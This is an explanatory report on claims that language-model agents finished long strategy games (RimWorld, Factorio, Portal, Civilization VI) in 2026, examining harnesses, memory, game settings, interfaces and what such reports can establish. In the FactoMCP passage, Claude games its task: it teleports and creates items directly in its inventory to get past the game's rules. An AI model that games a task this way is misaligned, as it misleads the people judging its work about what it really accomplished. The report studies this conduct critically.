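# Long strategy games finished by language-model agents: how to judge what a reported completion shows

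## Agents, harnesses and what counts as finishing a strategy game

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads the state of a task, acts through software tools and sees the result. Programmers use agents mostly to write and repair software, but the same loop can play a video game once somebody connects the game to the tools. In 2026 people began to report that agents had finished long simulation games on their own. *AIが独力でSF開拓シム『RimWorld』をクリア！？* (焦生肉, 2026), an article on a Japanese gaming site, described OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra clearing the colony game RimWorld after being instructed to make every decision itself. The next month, *GPT-5.6 Sol can beat Factorio* (Madden, 2026) reported that another OpenAI model had launched the rocket that wins the factory game Factorio.

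A completion here means reaching an ending that the game defines, and a completion report is any public account of an agent doing so, such as a post, video, article or paper. These reports attract attention because the games take many hours and thousands of connected decisions, as much paid work does. How much a report shows depends on details that headlines leave out, most of them about the software around the model.

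### One cycle of play

Madden ran his model in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex works. Codex first assembles a prompt containing the instructions, a description of each available tool and the conversation so far. The model receives this text as tokens (words or pieces of words, each with its own number) and generates a response. If the response requests a tool, Codex runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This loop continues until the model responds with a message to the user, which returns control to the user.

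That stopping rule matters in a long game because an agent that asks whether it should carry on has ended its turn, and nothing more happens until somebody answers. People who attempt these runs therefore tend to start with an autonomous instruction, which tells the agent to play to the end without asking for permission, answers or help.

*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes connecting Claude Code, Anthropic's software agent, to the empire-building game Civilization VI through 76 text tools. One tool returns the state of the game in four lines, which include the turn (150 of 330), the treasury (628 gold), the number of cities (three) and the technology under research. There is no map. A second tool lists the agent's four units with their coordinates and health, and adds that an enemy man-at-arms stands two tiles away. In one cycle from that position, the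 model might reason in text that its wounded warrior will lose a fight and that an archer can shoot first, then request the attack. The game resolves the attack, and the tool returns the damage done. That output is added to the prompt, and the model might then write in a notes file that the neighbor has attacked and the city needs walls.

Other designs let the model do more in each cycle. In *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025), models played Factorio by writing short Python programs, with 10 functions for observing the world and 13 for acting on it. A single program could find the nearest iron ore, place a drill there, put a chest where the drill drops its ore and check that the drill was running. The model then saw only what the program printed and any error messages. Since one "step" can be a single move or a dozen, step counts from different projects usually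 can't be compared.

The harness is all the software around the model in a run (the loop, prompts, memory and helper tools). The interface is the part of the harness through which the agent sees the game and acts in it. Both affect how a run goes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model can't do on its own, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit of its working memory, so they built resets into the harness. In a game that takes all day, such a fix could determine whether the run reaches an ending.

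### Memory over a long run

This working memory is the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one query, including both input and output. Each cycle adds to the prompt, so a long enough run will overflow any fixed window. Hopkins and colleagues let their agents play for up to 5,000 steps. At an assumed 500 tokens a step, 5,000 steps would produce 2.5 million tokens of history.

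As a model's context window fills, the model recalls any given item in it less accurately, an effect that Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls "context rot". This is partly because the model relates every token to every other, so *n* tokens produce *n*² pairs, and doubling the length of the prompt quadruples the number of pairs. The decline is gradual and milder in some models than in others, but Anthropic's engineers observed it in all of them.

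The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the history with a much shorter version. Claude Code has the model summarize its own history, keeping design decisions and unsolved problems and discarding repetitive tool output. It then continues with the summary and the five most recently opened files. Codex compacts automatically once the history passes a set length. According to Bolin, its shortened version includes an encrypted item, so someone reading the run's log later can't see everything the agent carried forward. Hopkins and colleagues' harness condensed everything more than 32 steps old into a report of 1,024 tokens.

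Any summary loses information, and the harmful losses are details that seem trivial when the summary is written but matter hours later. An agent can partly solve this problem by writing notes to files during play and reading them back later, so that the information survives outside the context window. In Anthropic's example, Claude playing Pokémon kept exact tallies of its training over thousands of steps, mapped the places it had explored and recorded which attacks worked against which opponents, all without instructions on how to organize its notes. After each reset, it read them and continued. Notes can also mislead an agent, because they describe the game as it stood when they were written. An agent that trusts an old note may look for ore at a patch it emptied long ago.

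### Why colony, factory and empire games are hard

Memory matters more in these games because decisions affect one another. The harm from a choice may appear only much later, when the choice is hard or impossible to reverse. The Civilization VI agent in *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* had the strongest trade network on the map and allies on every border, while for about a hundred turns French culture spread through every city in the world. The agent noticed the threat too late to stop it peacefully. On turn 305 it destroyed Toulouse with two nuclear devices, and France won anyway. A player of such a game sees only part of the world at any moment, and an agent that works through text tools sees only what it asks for, so this one could miss a danger that the game hadn't really hidden.

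In Factorio the difficulty comes more from the number of parts that have to work together. Hopkins and colleagues estimate that basic electronic circuits, which a player needs early on, take at least ten coordinated machines handling about 15 items a minute. A single rocket component takes more than 60 machines and over 1,000 items a minute, and one misplaced machine can jam the whole factory. In their tests in early 2025, the best models struggled to coordinate more than six machines to make any product with over three ingredients. A rocket launch in October 2026 is a big advance on that result in less than two years.

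Some losses are also permanent. When a skilled colonist dies in RimWorld, the colony loses those skills, and the game's "commitment mode" disables manual saving, so the player can't return to an earlier point and try again. Even a recoverable loss can take up much of a run. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour test in the building game Minecraft, in which the model retreated to potato farming after an exploding monster blew it up. The model still got further than any other AI system had in that test.

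### How the three games are played, and what ends them

RimWorld puts the player in charge of a few people stranded on a distant planet. The player mostly sets priorities, such as building a wall or growing a crop, and controls colonists directly only in fights. Colonists need food, rest, shelter and recreation, and may break down if they go without. A program called the storyteller sends raids, cold snaps and other events, whose severity depends on the settings. RimWorld Wiki's *Endings* lists five ways to reach the credits, four of which require paid expansions. The fifth, in the base game, is to escape by spaceship. RimWorld Wiki's *Ship to the Stars (ending)* says the player can either travel to a ship that the game offers or build one. The ship takes 15 days of game time to start up, and the colony has to hold off attackers throughout. Only one person, who can be a prisoner, needs to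 leave on it. A colony fails when all of its people are dead or kidnapped, but the player can still bring in newcomers and start again in the ruins.

In Factorio, an engineer crash-lands on an alien planet and builds an automated factory, from hand-fed furnaces up to oil refineries and robots. Research unlocks each new stage, and the technology for the rocket silo requires about 300 times as much as the early automation research. Launching a rocket wins the base game and consumes on the order of ten million units of raw material. The game has no rival to beat and no deadline. The main threat is native creatures that the factory's pollution provokes, and a "peaceful" setting stops them from attacking first. An expansion, Space Age, moves the goal from a rocket launch to interstellar travel, so "finished Factorio" can describe two very different achievements.

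Civilization VI is a turn-based game played on a hexagonal grid. Each player grows a single settlement into a world power by founding cities, researching technologies, trading, negotiating and fighting, usually against several computer-controlled rivals. A player can win through science, culture, domination, religion or diplomacy, or by having the highest score if nobody has won by the last turn. The game ends as soon as one player wins, so an agent can lead on most measures and still lose to a rival pursuing a different type of victory.

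### Finishing, winning, scoring and playing well

RimWorld and Factorio have no opponent racing toward the same goal, so a slow or clumsy player who avoids disaster can still complete them. Winning Civilization VI is a different sort of result because the player must win before any rival does, and better rivals leave less time.

A high score is also different from a completion. Hopkins and colleagues left an ending out of their open-ended test, reasoning that a task no longer distinguishes between strong models once they can all finish it. They instead scored the value of everything a factory produced. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's median score was clearly higher than Llama 3.3 70B's (293,206 against 54,998), but neither model came close to launching a rocket.

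Finishing also doesn't imply efficient play. Madden acknowledges that his agent launched its rocket only by carrying supplies back and forth between parts of the factory that it had failed to connect. The game's ending is the same whether the factory is tidy or barely works.

The kind of system that played also matters. Some earlier game-playing programs learned a single game by playing it millions of times and adjusting their internal parameters, and a win by one of them is little evidence of what it could do elsewhere. A general language model is trained on a broad range of text and works out its moves by reasoning. Its parameters stay fixed during the run, so anything it learns while playing has to be kept in its prompt or notes. These differences make a completion by such a model interesting beyond the game. However, the model's training text may well have included years of strategy guides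 for that game, which makes it hard to tell how much the model relied on prior knowledge.

### What a completion report can be taken to claim

Readers and authors of completion reports often have different claims in mind. The six claims below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, but evidence for one doesn't always support the next. For example, an agent could win every time because of an elaborate harness, which would support the third claim but leave the fourth unresolved.

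1. This run ended in a win. The evidence is a record of the ending itself, such as the credits or a saved game, together with the game's version and settings and a log that connects the ending to the run in question.

2. This model with this harness can win. One real win is enough to show that something is possible. But the report has to identify the model and describe the harness well enough for somebody else to try the same thing, and it has to list every intervention, meaning anything a person did to the run after it started.

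3. It wins reliably. This takes repeated runs from fresh starts, preferably on different maps, under settings that the experimenter fixed beforehand. The failures have to be in the count, including runs that somebody abandoned early.

4. The model alone deserves the credit. Here the evidence is comparison, changing one thing at a time: the same model with a plainer harness, a different model in the same harness, a run without web search, or a version of the game with altered rules, where memorized guides are less use.

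5. It plays like a person. Support for this requires a human baseline, which is the measured results of a stated group of people on the same game under stated conditions. The people and the agent should have comparable views of the game and comparable controls, and the report should measure their time in the same way. If the claim is about style of play as well as results, somebody also has to compare the decisions and the mistakes.

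6. It can carry out other long tasks. The most direct evidence is performance on those tasks. A game result can stand in for it only if, across a good number of models, the ones that do better at the game also turn out to do better at the other work.

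## Establishing what was finished: the RimWorld and Factorio runs

To judge whether a run ended in a win, a reader first needs to know which ending the agent reached, on what settings, and how long it took. 焦生肉 prints the full instruction for the RimWorld run but says little about what happened in the colony. Madden describes how his Factorio run went and where the agent struggled, but leaves out the starting instruction.

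### The RimWorld run

友好的なアポクリトン ("Friendly Apocriton"), a video maker who specializes in RimWorld, ran the experiment, and 焦生肉 reported it on September 7, 2026. Apocriton connected GPT-6 Astra to the game through RimMolt, a newly released mod (a player-made add-on) that links AI software to RimWorld. The mod's developer goes by leopoko, according to PlayGround.ru's *Нейросеть GPT-6 Astra самостоятельно прошла RimWorld в режиме с 1 жизнью*. That article covers the same experiment, so the two accounts are evidence of a single win.

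In the opening instruction, Apocriton told the agent to start RimWorld, play it through RimMolt and keep playing until it escaped by spaceship, without stopping for any reason or asking Apocriton for permission or answers. Apocriton wrote that a technical fault that blocked progress would also be important data, and that the agent should carry on regardless. The agent had full access rights for the task and could search the web and work with files. It was told not to edit the game's files directly or use developer mode, a testing menu that lets a player create items or remove threats at will. As far as 焦生肉 describes, only the instruction kept the agent from doing either.

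The run halted once. 焦生肉 writes that the game could not progress at all and that Apocriton then gave a similar instruction again. In this second instruction, Apocriton told the agent never again to stop the game to seek approval and warned that any further stop would have to count as a defect in GPT-6. The agent had therefore probably ended its turn by asking for permission, despite the ban, and nothing more happened until Apocriton replied. A technical fault may have prompted the request. The second instruction omits the settings and contains no advice about how to play. Its text is in two blocks, each ending with its own command, so Apocriton may have sent two messages.

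Besides using RimMolt, the agent searched the web, operated the mouse and keyboard through a feature called Computer Use, and wrote its own strategy guide in files that it consulted during play. At the end, everyone in the colony, including a pet chinchilla, left the planet.

### What the RimWorld settings did to the difficulty

Apocriton's instruction fixed most of the settings, some of which made the game easier and some harder. The storyteller was Cassandra, RimWorld's classic choice, which sends threats that grow over time with quieter spells in between. RimWorld sizes its raids partly by the colony's wealth and population, so an agent that spends a long time getting rich faces larger attacks. Cassandra's threats come fairly regularly, whereas another storyteller, Randy Random, may send several disasters in a row or none for a long time, which would make a single result depend more on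 luck.

The difficulty level, Community Builder, probably mattered more. It is the second easiest of the game's six presets, after Peaceful, and 焦生肉 also describes the difficulty as relatively low. Raids are much smaller than on the higher levels, and colonists get a mood bonus, so they break down less often. The level may have helped most at the end, because the ship attracts attackers throughout its 15-day startup and Community Builder makes them weaker.

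Commitment mode, by contrast, made the run harder, because the agent couldn't reload an earlier save after losing a fight. A colony can still recover after losing several people, and a player can abandon a doomed colony and start another, so PlayGround.ru's description of it as a mode with one life is a little too strong. 焦生肉 doesn't report how many colonies the agent started.

The agent could reroll the landing site and the first colonists as often as it liked, which made the start easier. It could also change the seed, the value from which the game generates a planet, until it found an easy one. RimWorld assigns colonists' skills and weaknesses at random, and an unlucky group might include nobody who can treat wounds, or somebody who refuses to fight. The landing site matters because crops grow all year in warm regions but only part of the year in cold ones. Rerolling lets an agent avoid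 these problems before the game begins. Many human players do the same, but a win from a favorable start doesn't show how the agent would cope with an average one.

Apocriton did limit this freedom by requiring the agent to keep the planet's size, climate, population and factions at their defaults, so the agent couldn't make the whole planet mild or remove hostile groups. The instruction doesn't mention the starting scenario, which determines how many people arrive and what they bring. RimWorld's scenarios range from a rich explorer with advanced equipment to one naked person with nothing, so the choice of scenario could change the difficulty a great deal.

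Besides RimMolt, Apocriton installed several mods that speed up the game or show more information on screen. 焦生肉 describes the game as otherwise unmodified. The speed mods let an hour of play cover more of the colony's life, but they don't necessarily make the colony's problems easier.

### What the RimWorld report leaves open

焦生肉 reports the escape but doesn't say whether the colony built its own ship or traveled to the one the game offers, and the two routes test different abilities. Building a ship takes long research and a large stock of rare materials. The colony has to become industrial and fairly wealthy, which attracts larger raids. Traveling to the ready-made ship avoids most of that work, but the colonists have to cross the planet with enough food and then defend a place they have only just reached. The reported evacuation of everyone is more than the ending requires. If the agent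 built the ship, it also had to build a separate berth for each person, so the same final scene could reflect quite different amounts of work.

焦生肉's figure of about 15 hours is active time, the hours the agent spent working. It does not establish game time, measured on the game's own clock, or elapsed time, measured from start to finish including idle periods. The release date gives a rough ceiling on elapsed time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3, four days before the article. If Apocriton used the public release, the whole run took less than five days. Apocriton later said that even the top subscription plan had barely allowed enough continuous running, so a repeat of the run on a cheaper plan would probably face forced pauses.

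It is also unclear which paid expansions Apocriton had installed. Expansions add events, enemies and equipment as well as endings, so "the spaceship ending" doesn't fully identify the game the agent played.

Apocriton has published video of the run, a follow-up discussion and a folder of the agent's own files, so much of this should be possible to check. For someone who wants to rely on the result, the details to check are the route to the ship, the starting scenario, any abandoned colonies and the last thing the agent wrote before the halt. The agent's files may be especially useful for the route, because an agent that built a ship over many hours would probably have kept notes on the parts it still needed.

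### The Factorio run

Madden published his result on October 31, 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, launched the rocket after 13.5 hours of game time with enemies turned off. He used a low thinking level, which reduces how much the model reasons before it acts, so the result may not reflect the best the model can do. He plans to test other levels and other models.

Madden hadn't planned to take the run as far as a rocket. In Factorio, laboratories consume colored science packs to unlock technologies, and later colors generally need longer production chains. Red packs take copper plates and iron gears, while blue ones also require oil processing. Madden meant to end the run after the research that uses blue packs, because he expected the factory to have trouble growing at that stage. The agent did so well that he let it continue. The factory did have trouble growing, but later than he expected,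 and this slowed the agent significantly.

Moving the end point is reasonable in an exploratory project, but Madden's post doesn't make clear whether he had to change the agent's instructions to do it. If he had originally told the agent to stop after blue science, he must have given it a new goal partway through, which would be an intervention. If the goal was a rocket from the beginning, he only had to let the run continue.

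The post also doesn't give active or elapsed time. The model could have worked for much more or less than the 13.5 hours on the game's clock, depending on how fast the game ran and whether it paused while the model was reasoning. The figure therefore isn't comparable with the 15 hours in RimWorld.

Madden gives fairly good evidence of the launch itself. He recorded the entire run and published a timelapse, and his software logged production throughout. His chart of total production marks when the agent reached each stage of research. A steadily growing record is harder to confuse with one from another game than a single picture of a rocket is.

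### How the Python library limited the agent

The agent played by writing Python code that called a small library, and a program that Madden calls a game manager connected it to Factorio. The library enforced restrictions that human players face. Madden gives two examples: a player's character can build or pick things up only within a certain distance, and fog of war hides the parts of the map that the player hasn't explored or can't currently observe.

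Under these limits, an agent has to explore far enough to find a distant patch of ore, then walk there carrying a furnace, before it can place the furnace next to the ore. If it tries to build from the other side of the map, the attempt should fail. Walking and exploring use up game time, so the 13.5 hours would mean much less without these restrictions.

An agent without such limits may skip most of the game. The developer of FactoMCP, another tool for connecting language models to Factorio, describes an early case in *claude plays factorio* (2026). Claude had access to Lua, the game's scripting language, and no guidance about playing by the rules. It teleported instead of walking, and when mining didn't work as it expected, it created items directly in its inventory. In response, the developer wrote more specific tools meant to follow the rules, but the general Lua command stayed available.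 In the forum thread *Factorio MCP Server*, the developer says play should be more or less legitimate as long as the agent uses the other tools.

Madden's description is stronger because he says his library enforces the restrictions. Taken literally, it also covers walking speed, crafting time and inventory size, although he doesn't mention those. Inventory size could matter a lot in this run because the agent ended up carrying so much by hand.

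### Carrying supplies in place of missing links

Hopkins and colleagues' 2025 release notes for version 0.3.0 of the Factorio Learning Environment include a small example of a missing link in a factory. An agent builds a factory that has to make 16 iron gears a minute. Each gear takes two iron plates, so the factory needs 32 plates a minute. One electric drill mines 30 pieces of ore a minute, which isn't quite enough, so the agent places two drills and puts a furnace next to each. It then sets up an assembling machine some distance away.

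All of these machines have power, but the factory still can't make gears on its own because nothing moves the plates from the furnaces to the assembling machine. The agent tries to connect them with a conveyor belt and finds storage chests in the way. It removes the chests at the furnaces and tries again, but another chest is blocking the assembling machine. It removes that one too and completes the belt, and the factory reaches its target.

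An agent that couldn't finish the belt could carry the plates to the assembling machine itself. Madden's agent did this on a much larger scale late in the game, which is how it launched a rocket from a poorly connected factory. The launch still counts as a completion, but it is weaker evidence that the model can design a factory that makes rockets, because the agent had to move materials between machines itself.

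Hopkins and colleagues had already reported this habit in September 2025, when they found that many successful agents moved resources by hand and used chests as buffers on the harder tasks. To limit this, they make the agent leave the factory alone for 60 seconds before they check its output. Items already in a chest can still help the agent pass, and the researchers note that higher production targets would make carrying by hand infeasible. A rocket launch involves no such check, because the game accepts the parts however they arrive. Production figures from a few minutes in which the agent did nothing would show how much of Madden's factory could run without the agent.

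### What turning off the enemies changed

Madden describes his run as peaceful, with "no biters", the creatures that attack factories. He could mean Factorio's peaceful mode, which leaves biters and their nests on the map, or a separate setting that removes them. If nests remained, the agent might have had to clear them to use some ore or building land. Under either setting, it didn't have to defend the factory against unprovoked attacks.

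Madden's agent could skip defense, which is a large part of the game on default settings. Hostile creatures grow stronger with time and as the factory's pollution spreads. A player has to make ammunition, build turrets and walls, repair damage and research better weapons, which takes materials and attention away from the rocket.

The agent could also work slowly. Carrying supplies by hand takes a lot of time, which is risky in a game with enemies because attackers are strongest in the late stages. If an attack came while the agent was carrying parts on the far side of the factory, it might have to abandon the delivery to fight. Without enemies, a poorly connected factory can still launch a rocket as long as the agent keeps going.

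The RimWorld agent had to survive raids, although weak ones. Madden's Factorio launch came in a peaceful run, and he says non-peaceful runs are still to come, so the launch does not count as a win on the game's default settings.

### From 7 tasks out of 24 to a rocket

The Factorio Learning Environment gives some idea of how much agents had to improve. In early 2025, Hopkins and colleagues set 24 "lab-play" tasks besides their open-ended test. In each task, an agent had to build a production line for one item. The simplest, iron ore, needed at most two machines, and the most complex needed close to 100. The agent started with all technology unlocked and everything it needed to build the line, so it didn't have to gather resources or do research.

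The agent then had 128 calls to the game to reach a target rate, which for solid items was 16 in a 60-second test. Hopkins and colleagues ran each task four times with each of six models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, completing 7 of the 24 tasks according to the paper, although The Decoder reports 15. On the harder tasks, agents tended to progress quickly and then stall, often because they broke working parts of the factory while trying to extend it.

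In the open-ended test, which was closer to a normal game, the models remained far from launching a rocket. Hopkins and colleagues gave each agent eight independent runs and recorded milestones, such as making a type of item for the first time. Claude reached 28 milestones and Llama 3.3 70B reached 26, although Claude's median production score was more than five times higher. Claude built and powered a laboratory and unlocked electric inserters, the arms that move items between machines, but these are early steps in Factorio.

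The environment has changed since then. Factorio Learning Environment's *Multi-Agent Factorio* (2025) describes version 0.2, which added games with several cooperating agents, agents that can reflect and backtrack, and agents that use images. With version 0.3.0, Hopkins and colleagues reported that models had succeeded for the first time on tasks in the harder half of the set. By then, open-source models had matched the best results from May and succeeded in making electronic circuits, steel, sulfur and plastic.

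These results aren't directly comparable with the original 7 of 24. For version 0.3.0, the researchers counted a task as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded, and the runs lasted 64 steps. The NeurIPS 2025 paper by Hopkins and colleagues has 33 tasks in three settings. Any score quoted from this environment should therefore include the version and the number of attempts.

The September 2025 tests are more useful for showing what kept going wrong. Average error rates were 23% for Claude Opus 4.1, 25% for GPT-5, 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 41% for Grok 4. Hopkins and colleagues found that Claude made no syntax errors. Instead, 97.7% of its errors came from valid code that didn't match the state of the game. For example, an agent might try to put a machine where another one already stands. GPT-5 usually recovered from its errors, whereas Grok 4 often got stuck repeating failed repairs.

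Hopkins and colleagues concluded that leading models were "shockingly bad at playing Factorio" by human standards, and they expected the game to resist saturation for the foreseeable future. Madden's rocket came 13 months later. The description of models that could barely automate a complex product is now out of date, but the launch doesn't strictly refute the forecast, since their score has no upper limit and a factory can keep growing long after the first rocket.

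In April 2026, the developer of FactoMCP was still struggling to get Claude Code through the early game. *claude plays factorio 2* (2026) describes a factory that produced a few red science packs before it went wrong because Claude had put iron and copper plates in the same chest. The iron came out first and all of it became gears, so the factory had the wrong mix of parts. The developer thought Claude could write code for the game quite well but got confused when it had to deal with coordinates.

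Five days later, in *Claude Plays Factorio* (2026), the same developer reported spending about an hour trying to get two coal drills to feed each other, a standard early arrangement. Claude was convinced that the drills needed a two-tile gap, probably because it fueled the first drill before placing the second. A piece of coal then fell where the second drill had to go and blocked it. Human players soon learn to avoid this, but the developer had to explain it to Claude several times.

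That project never produced a complete working line from ore to furnace to assembling machine to laboratory. In the latest attempt described in *Factorio MCP Server*, Claude built the machines for red and green science packs, then fed them parts it had made by hand. Usage limits also prevented the developer from leaving it running for days. The developer had tested only Anthropic's models in one harness, so these failures show how hard the task was for those models in that harness, not for every agent available at the time.

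Madden had also been working on the problem for some time. His earlier post *We got Claude Code playing Factorio* describes a project with a similar game manager, but its library was for Bash, a command-line language, rather than Python. He also published *Towards beating Factorio autonomously* and *Faketorio* before the rocket launch. In his previous attempts with GPT-5.5, the model failed to use transport belts at all. Without belts, an agent has to carry everything, which quickly becomes impractical as the factory grows.

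GPT-5.6 Sol's success with belts was therefore a real improvement, but it is hard to say how much came from the model. Madden doesn't specify which library the GPT-5.5 attempts used. FactoMCP's developer considered it close to hopeless to work out what belts are doing from a list of their individual pieces, and planned to write special tools for this in *Factorio MCP Server*. If Madden's Python library described belts more clearly than his earlier one, some of the improvement came from the interface. Running GPT-5.5 with the new library would be a simple way to find out.

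### Portal and Minecraft

The model that finished RimWorld has also finished Portal, a puzzle game set in a series of three-dimensional test chambers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* puts the token cost at $571. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the run took 3,336 tool calls and that CozyBlaze, the enthusiast who set it up, actually paid for it with a $200 subscription. The run averaged one call every 26 seconds, at about 17 cents per call based on the token cost.

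tbreak reports that the agent received screenshots and the player's coordinates and worked through every chamber. It had no walkthrough or scripted help, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours*. This is a clear ending, but Portal is a different type of challenge from RimWorld or Factorio. The chambers come in a fixed order, and a poor solution to one of them doesn't leave the player short of food or iron in the next. An agent can keep trying until it finds something that works.

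GPT-6 Astra did less well in Minecraft, which is more open-ended. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, ran the 141-hour test in which the agent ended up farming potatoes. Takenaka (2026) writes in *最新AI「GPT-6 Astra」が『マインクラフト』でクリーパーの襲撃に遭い“トラウマ化”。ビビりまくってジャガイモ栽培しかできなくなる* that play had been going smoothly until a creeper exploded, after which the agent suddenly became passive. Vals AI's September 16 announcement reported progress, not a completion. The agent kept running but stopped making progress toward an ending, and an instruction never to stop wouldn't fix that.

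| Game | Model and report | Settings | Ending | Time | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RimWorld | GPT-6 Astra (焦生肉) | Cassandra; Community Builder; commitment mode; free choice of start; RimMolt plus speed and display mods | Whole colony escaped by spaceship | About 15 hours active | Route to the ship; scenario; expansions; number of colonies started; elapsed and game time; exact cause of the halt |
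| Factorio | GPT-5.6 Sol, low thinking level (Madden) | Enemies off; Python library enforcing reach and fog of war | Rocket launch | 13.5 hours of game time | Instruction; interventions; number of attempts; map settings; active and elapsed time; share of supplies carried by hand |
| Portal | GPT-6 Astra (OODA Loop; tbreak) | Screenshots and player coordinates; no walkthrough | All test chambers finished | 24 hours | Number of attempts; interventions; whether the 24 hours include idle time |
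| Minecraft | GPT-6 Astra (Tom's Hardware; Takenaka) | Vals AI's own test | No completion reported | 141 hours | Difficulty; interface; whether the agent would have recovered with more time |

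## Checking what the agent could see and do

Two agents that finish the same game may have done quite different tasks, because the interface determines what each agent sees and how much a single command accomplishes. A structured-state interface, such as Madden's Factorio library, gives the agent the game's state as text or data and accepts commands. A screen interface gives the agent images of the screen, and the agent acts by mouse and keyboard or controller, as a human player does. Some runs mix the two, as when the RimWorld agent used both the RimMolt mod and a mouse and keyboard.

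Five questions bring out most of the differences:

- What does the agent see without asking?
- What does it learn only if it asks?
- How much can it do with one command?
- Does the game wait while the model reasons?
- Does the interface reveal things that a player would have to find out?

### What a Civilization VI agent reads

The 76-tool interface for Civilization VI is a good place to start because its makers documented it in detail. Liam Wilkinson built it and described it in *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*. Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *CivBench*, then used it to test four models. (Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CivBench*, use the same name for a separate benchmark based on Civilization V.)

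Wilkinson's previous benchmark, 3,497 multiple-choice questions about UK government, was too easy. GPT-5 scored 99.26%, and he concluded that he had only measured recall, so he wanted to test what models can do. He got into Civilization VI through a debug port that the game's developers had left running, and built the tools with Claude Code, which also tested them by playing. Whenever play got stuck, they built a tool to get past the problem. This is a sensible way to find missing tools, but it shaped the interface around one company's models, which could favor Claude in a comparison.

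Of the 76 tools, 27 only read the state of the game. The others take actions such as moving units, choosing what a city builds, negotiating and ending the turn. Each reading tool runs a query inside the game, and ordinary code rather than a second language model turns the result into text, so the same query about the same position always returns the same text. The lines below come from sample positions in which the agent plays Scythia on turn 87 of 330.

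| What the agent reads | What it means |
|---|---|
| `Gold: 156 (+12/turn)` | The treasury holds 156 gold and gains 12 each turn |
| `Explored: 34% of land` | The agent has seen about a third of the map's land |
| `Babylon 245 > Scythia 198 > France 187 > Korea 156` | Scythia is second of the four players by score |
| `CAN ATTACK: Barbarian WARRIOR at (13,24)` | One of the agent's archers has an enemy in range |
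| `245 vs our 156 (1.6x) !! MUCH STRONGER` | Babylon's army is well ahead of the agent's |

These lines contain a good deal of interpretation, so the agent doesn't have to spot the barbarian, recognize it or work out whether an archer can reach it. Before the attack, another tool estimates that the archer will do about 45 points of damage, and in the sample the archer does 47. The interface also marks unexplored land as "fog" instead of leaving it out, so the agent can tell an empty place from an unknown one.

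Text loses some things that a map makes obvious. In the sample, the same barbarian is listed as two tiles away in one line and three tiles away in another, presumably because the lines measure from different points. A person looking at the map would see at once which of the player's units were in danger, but the agent has to work this out from pairs of coordinates.

### The sensorium effect

The agent sees this text only if it calls the right tool. Wilkinson calls the consequence the "sensorium effect", meaning that an agent that perceives a game only through separate queries misses whatever it doesn't query. A human player takes in the minimap, notifications and moving units all at once, often without looking for anything in particular. The agent has to decide to check each of these, and every check uses time and space in its context window.

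Two of Wilkinson's games illustrate the effect. In the one where the agent bombed Toulouse, it was playing Portugal and seemed close to a diplomatic victory until it noticed how far French culture had spread. France eventually won a different kind of victory from the one the agent was trying to prevent.

In the Portugal game, the agent's late discovery was a failure of attention, but some of what followed was a failure of the interface. Wilkinson writes that every tool the agent had built to respond to France failed, and a human player with working controls might have had better options at that point. A reader can often separate these two causes by checking the run's log, which should show which tool calls returned errors.

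The other game is stronger evidence. The agent played India under Gandhi, a leader whose advantages favor religion. While it built the leading science program, France spread Catholicism for 76 turns. A player wins by religion once its faith is the main one in every civilization, so this was a direct threat. The agent had tools for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them, but it did not notice the threat.

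Andrews and colleagues tested how common this is. They gave every agent the same playbook of more than 200 lines. It included the warning "You only know what you explicitly query" and advice to check all six types of victory every 20 turns, or 16 times in a full game. The agents checked only once every 30 to 75 turns, averaging 3.7 to 10 checks per game depending on the model. All the tools for monitoring the wider contest, including diplomacy, accounted for 0.96% to 2.13% of calls, excluding housekeeping calls such as ending the turn. The agents also didn't monitor more as the end of the game approached, when a rival's progress matters most.

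The agents lost 20 games. In all 20, a check would have revealed the rival's threat at least 20 turns before the end, and in eight of them the agent made no check during those last 20 turns. (An earlier abstract of *CivBench* (2026) gives the number as seven.)

| Model | Games | Wins | Defeats with no check in the last 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 3 of 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 1 of 5 |
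| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 0 | 4 of 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 23 | 3 | 8 of 20 |

All three wins were science victories in a scenario at Prince, the standard difficulty, where computer-controlled rivals get no special advantages. The agents lost all four games in a harder scenario that allowed only a military victory. Andrews and colleagues warn against ranking the models on so few games. The games date from April 2026, five months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so they show little about what the best current models would do.

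In 12 of the 20 defeats, the agent did check during the last 20 turns and lost anyway, perhaps because it was already too late or because it had no good response, so the interface can't be blamed for all of them. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that more checking would have prevented any defeat. They also didn't measure how often people check. Human players have to open a separate screen to follow some types of victory, and many probably forget to, although they can at least see foreign missionaries moving past.

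Forgetting may be part of the problem for the agents as well. At the end of each turn they wrote a diary entry that included their plans for the next five to ten turns. Andrews and colleagues took 142 specific commitments from these entries and checked whether the agent carried them out within ten turns, giving half credit for partial completion. The scores were 48.2% for Claude, 63.2% for GPT-5.4 and 65.8% for Gemini. Some of the missed commitments may have been sensible changes of plan, which this measure can't distinguish from neglect. But one of them was "Check victory progress", and the agent that missed it had already written itself a reminder, so the lack of a reminder can't be the whole problem.

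### How much one command does

Most calls in CivBench do one small thing, such as moving a unit or choosing a city's next building, and a full game takes thousands of them. A few calls do much more. For example, the playbook recommends setting a scout to explore automatically. The agent makes one good decision when it does this, and the game's own code then chooses the scout's route for as long as the scout survives.

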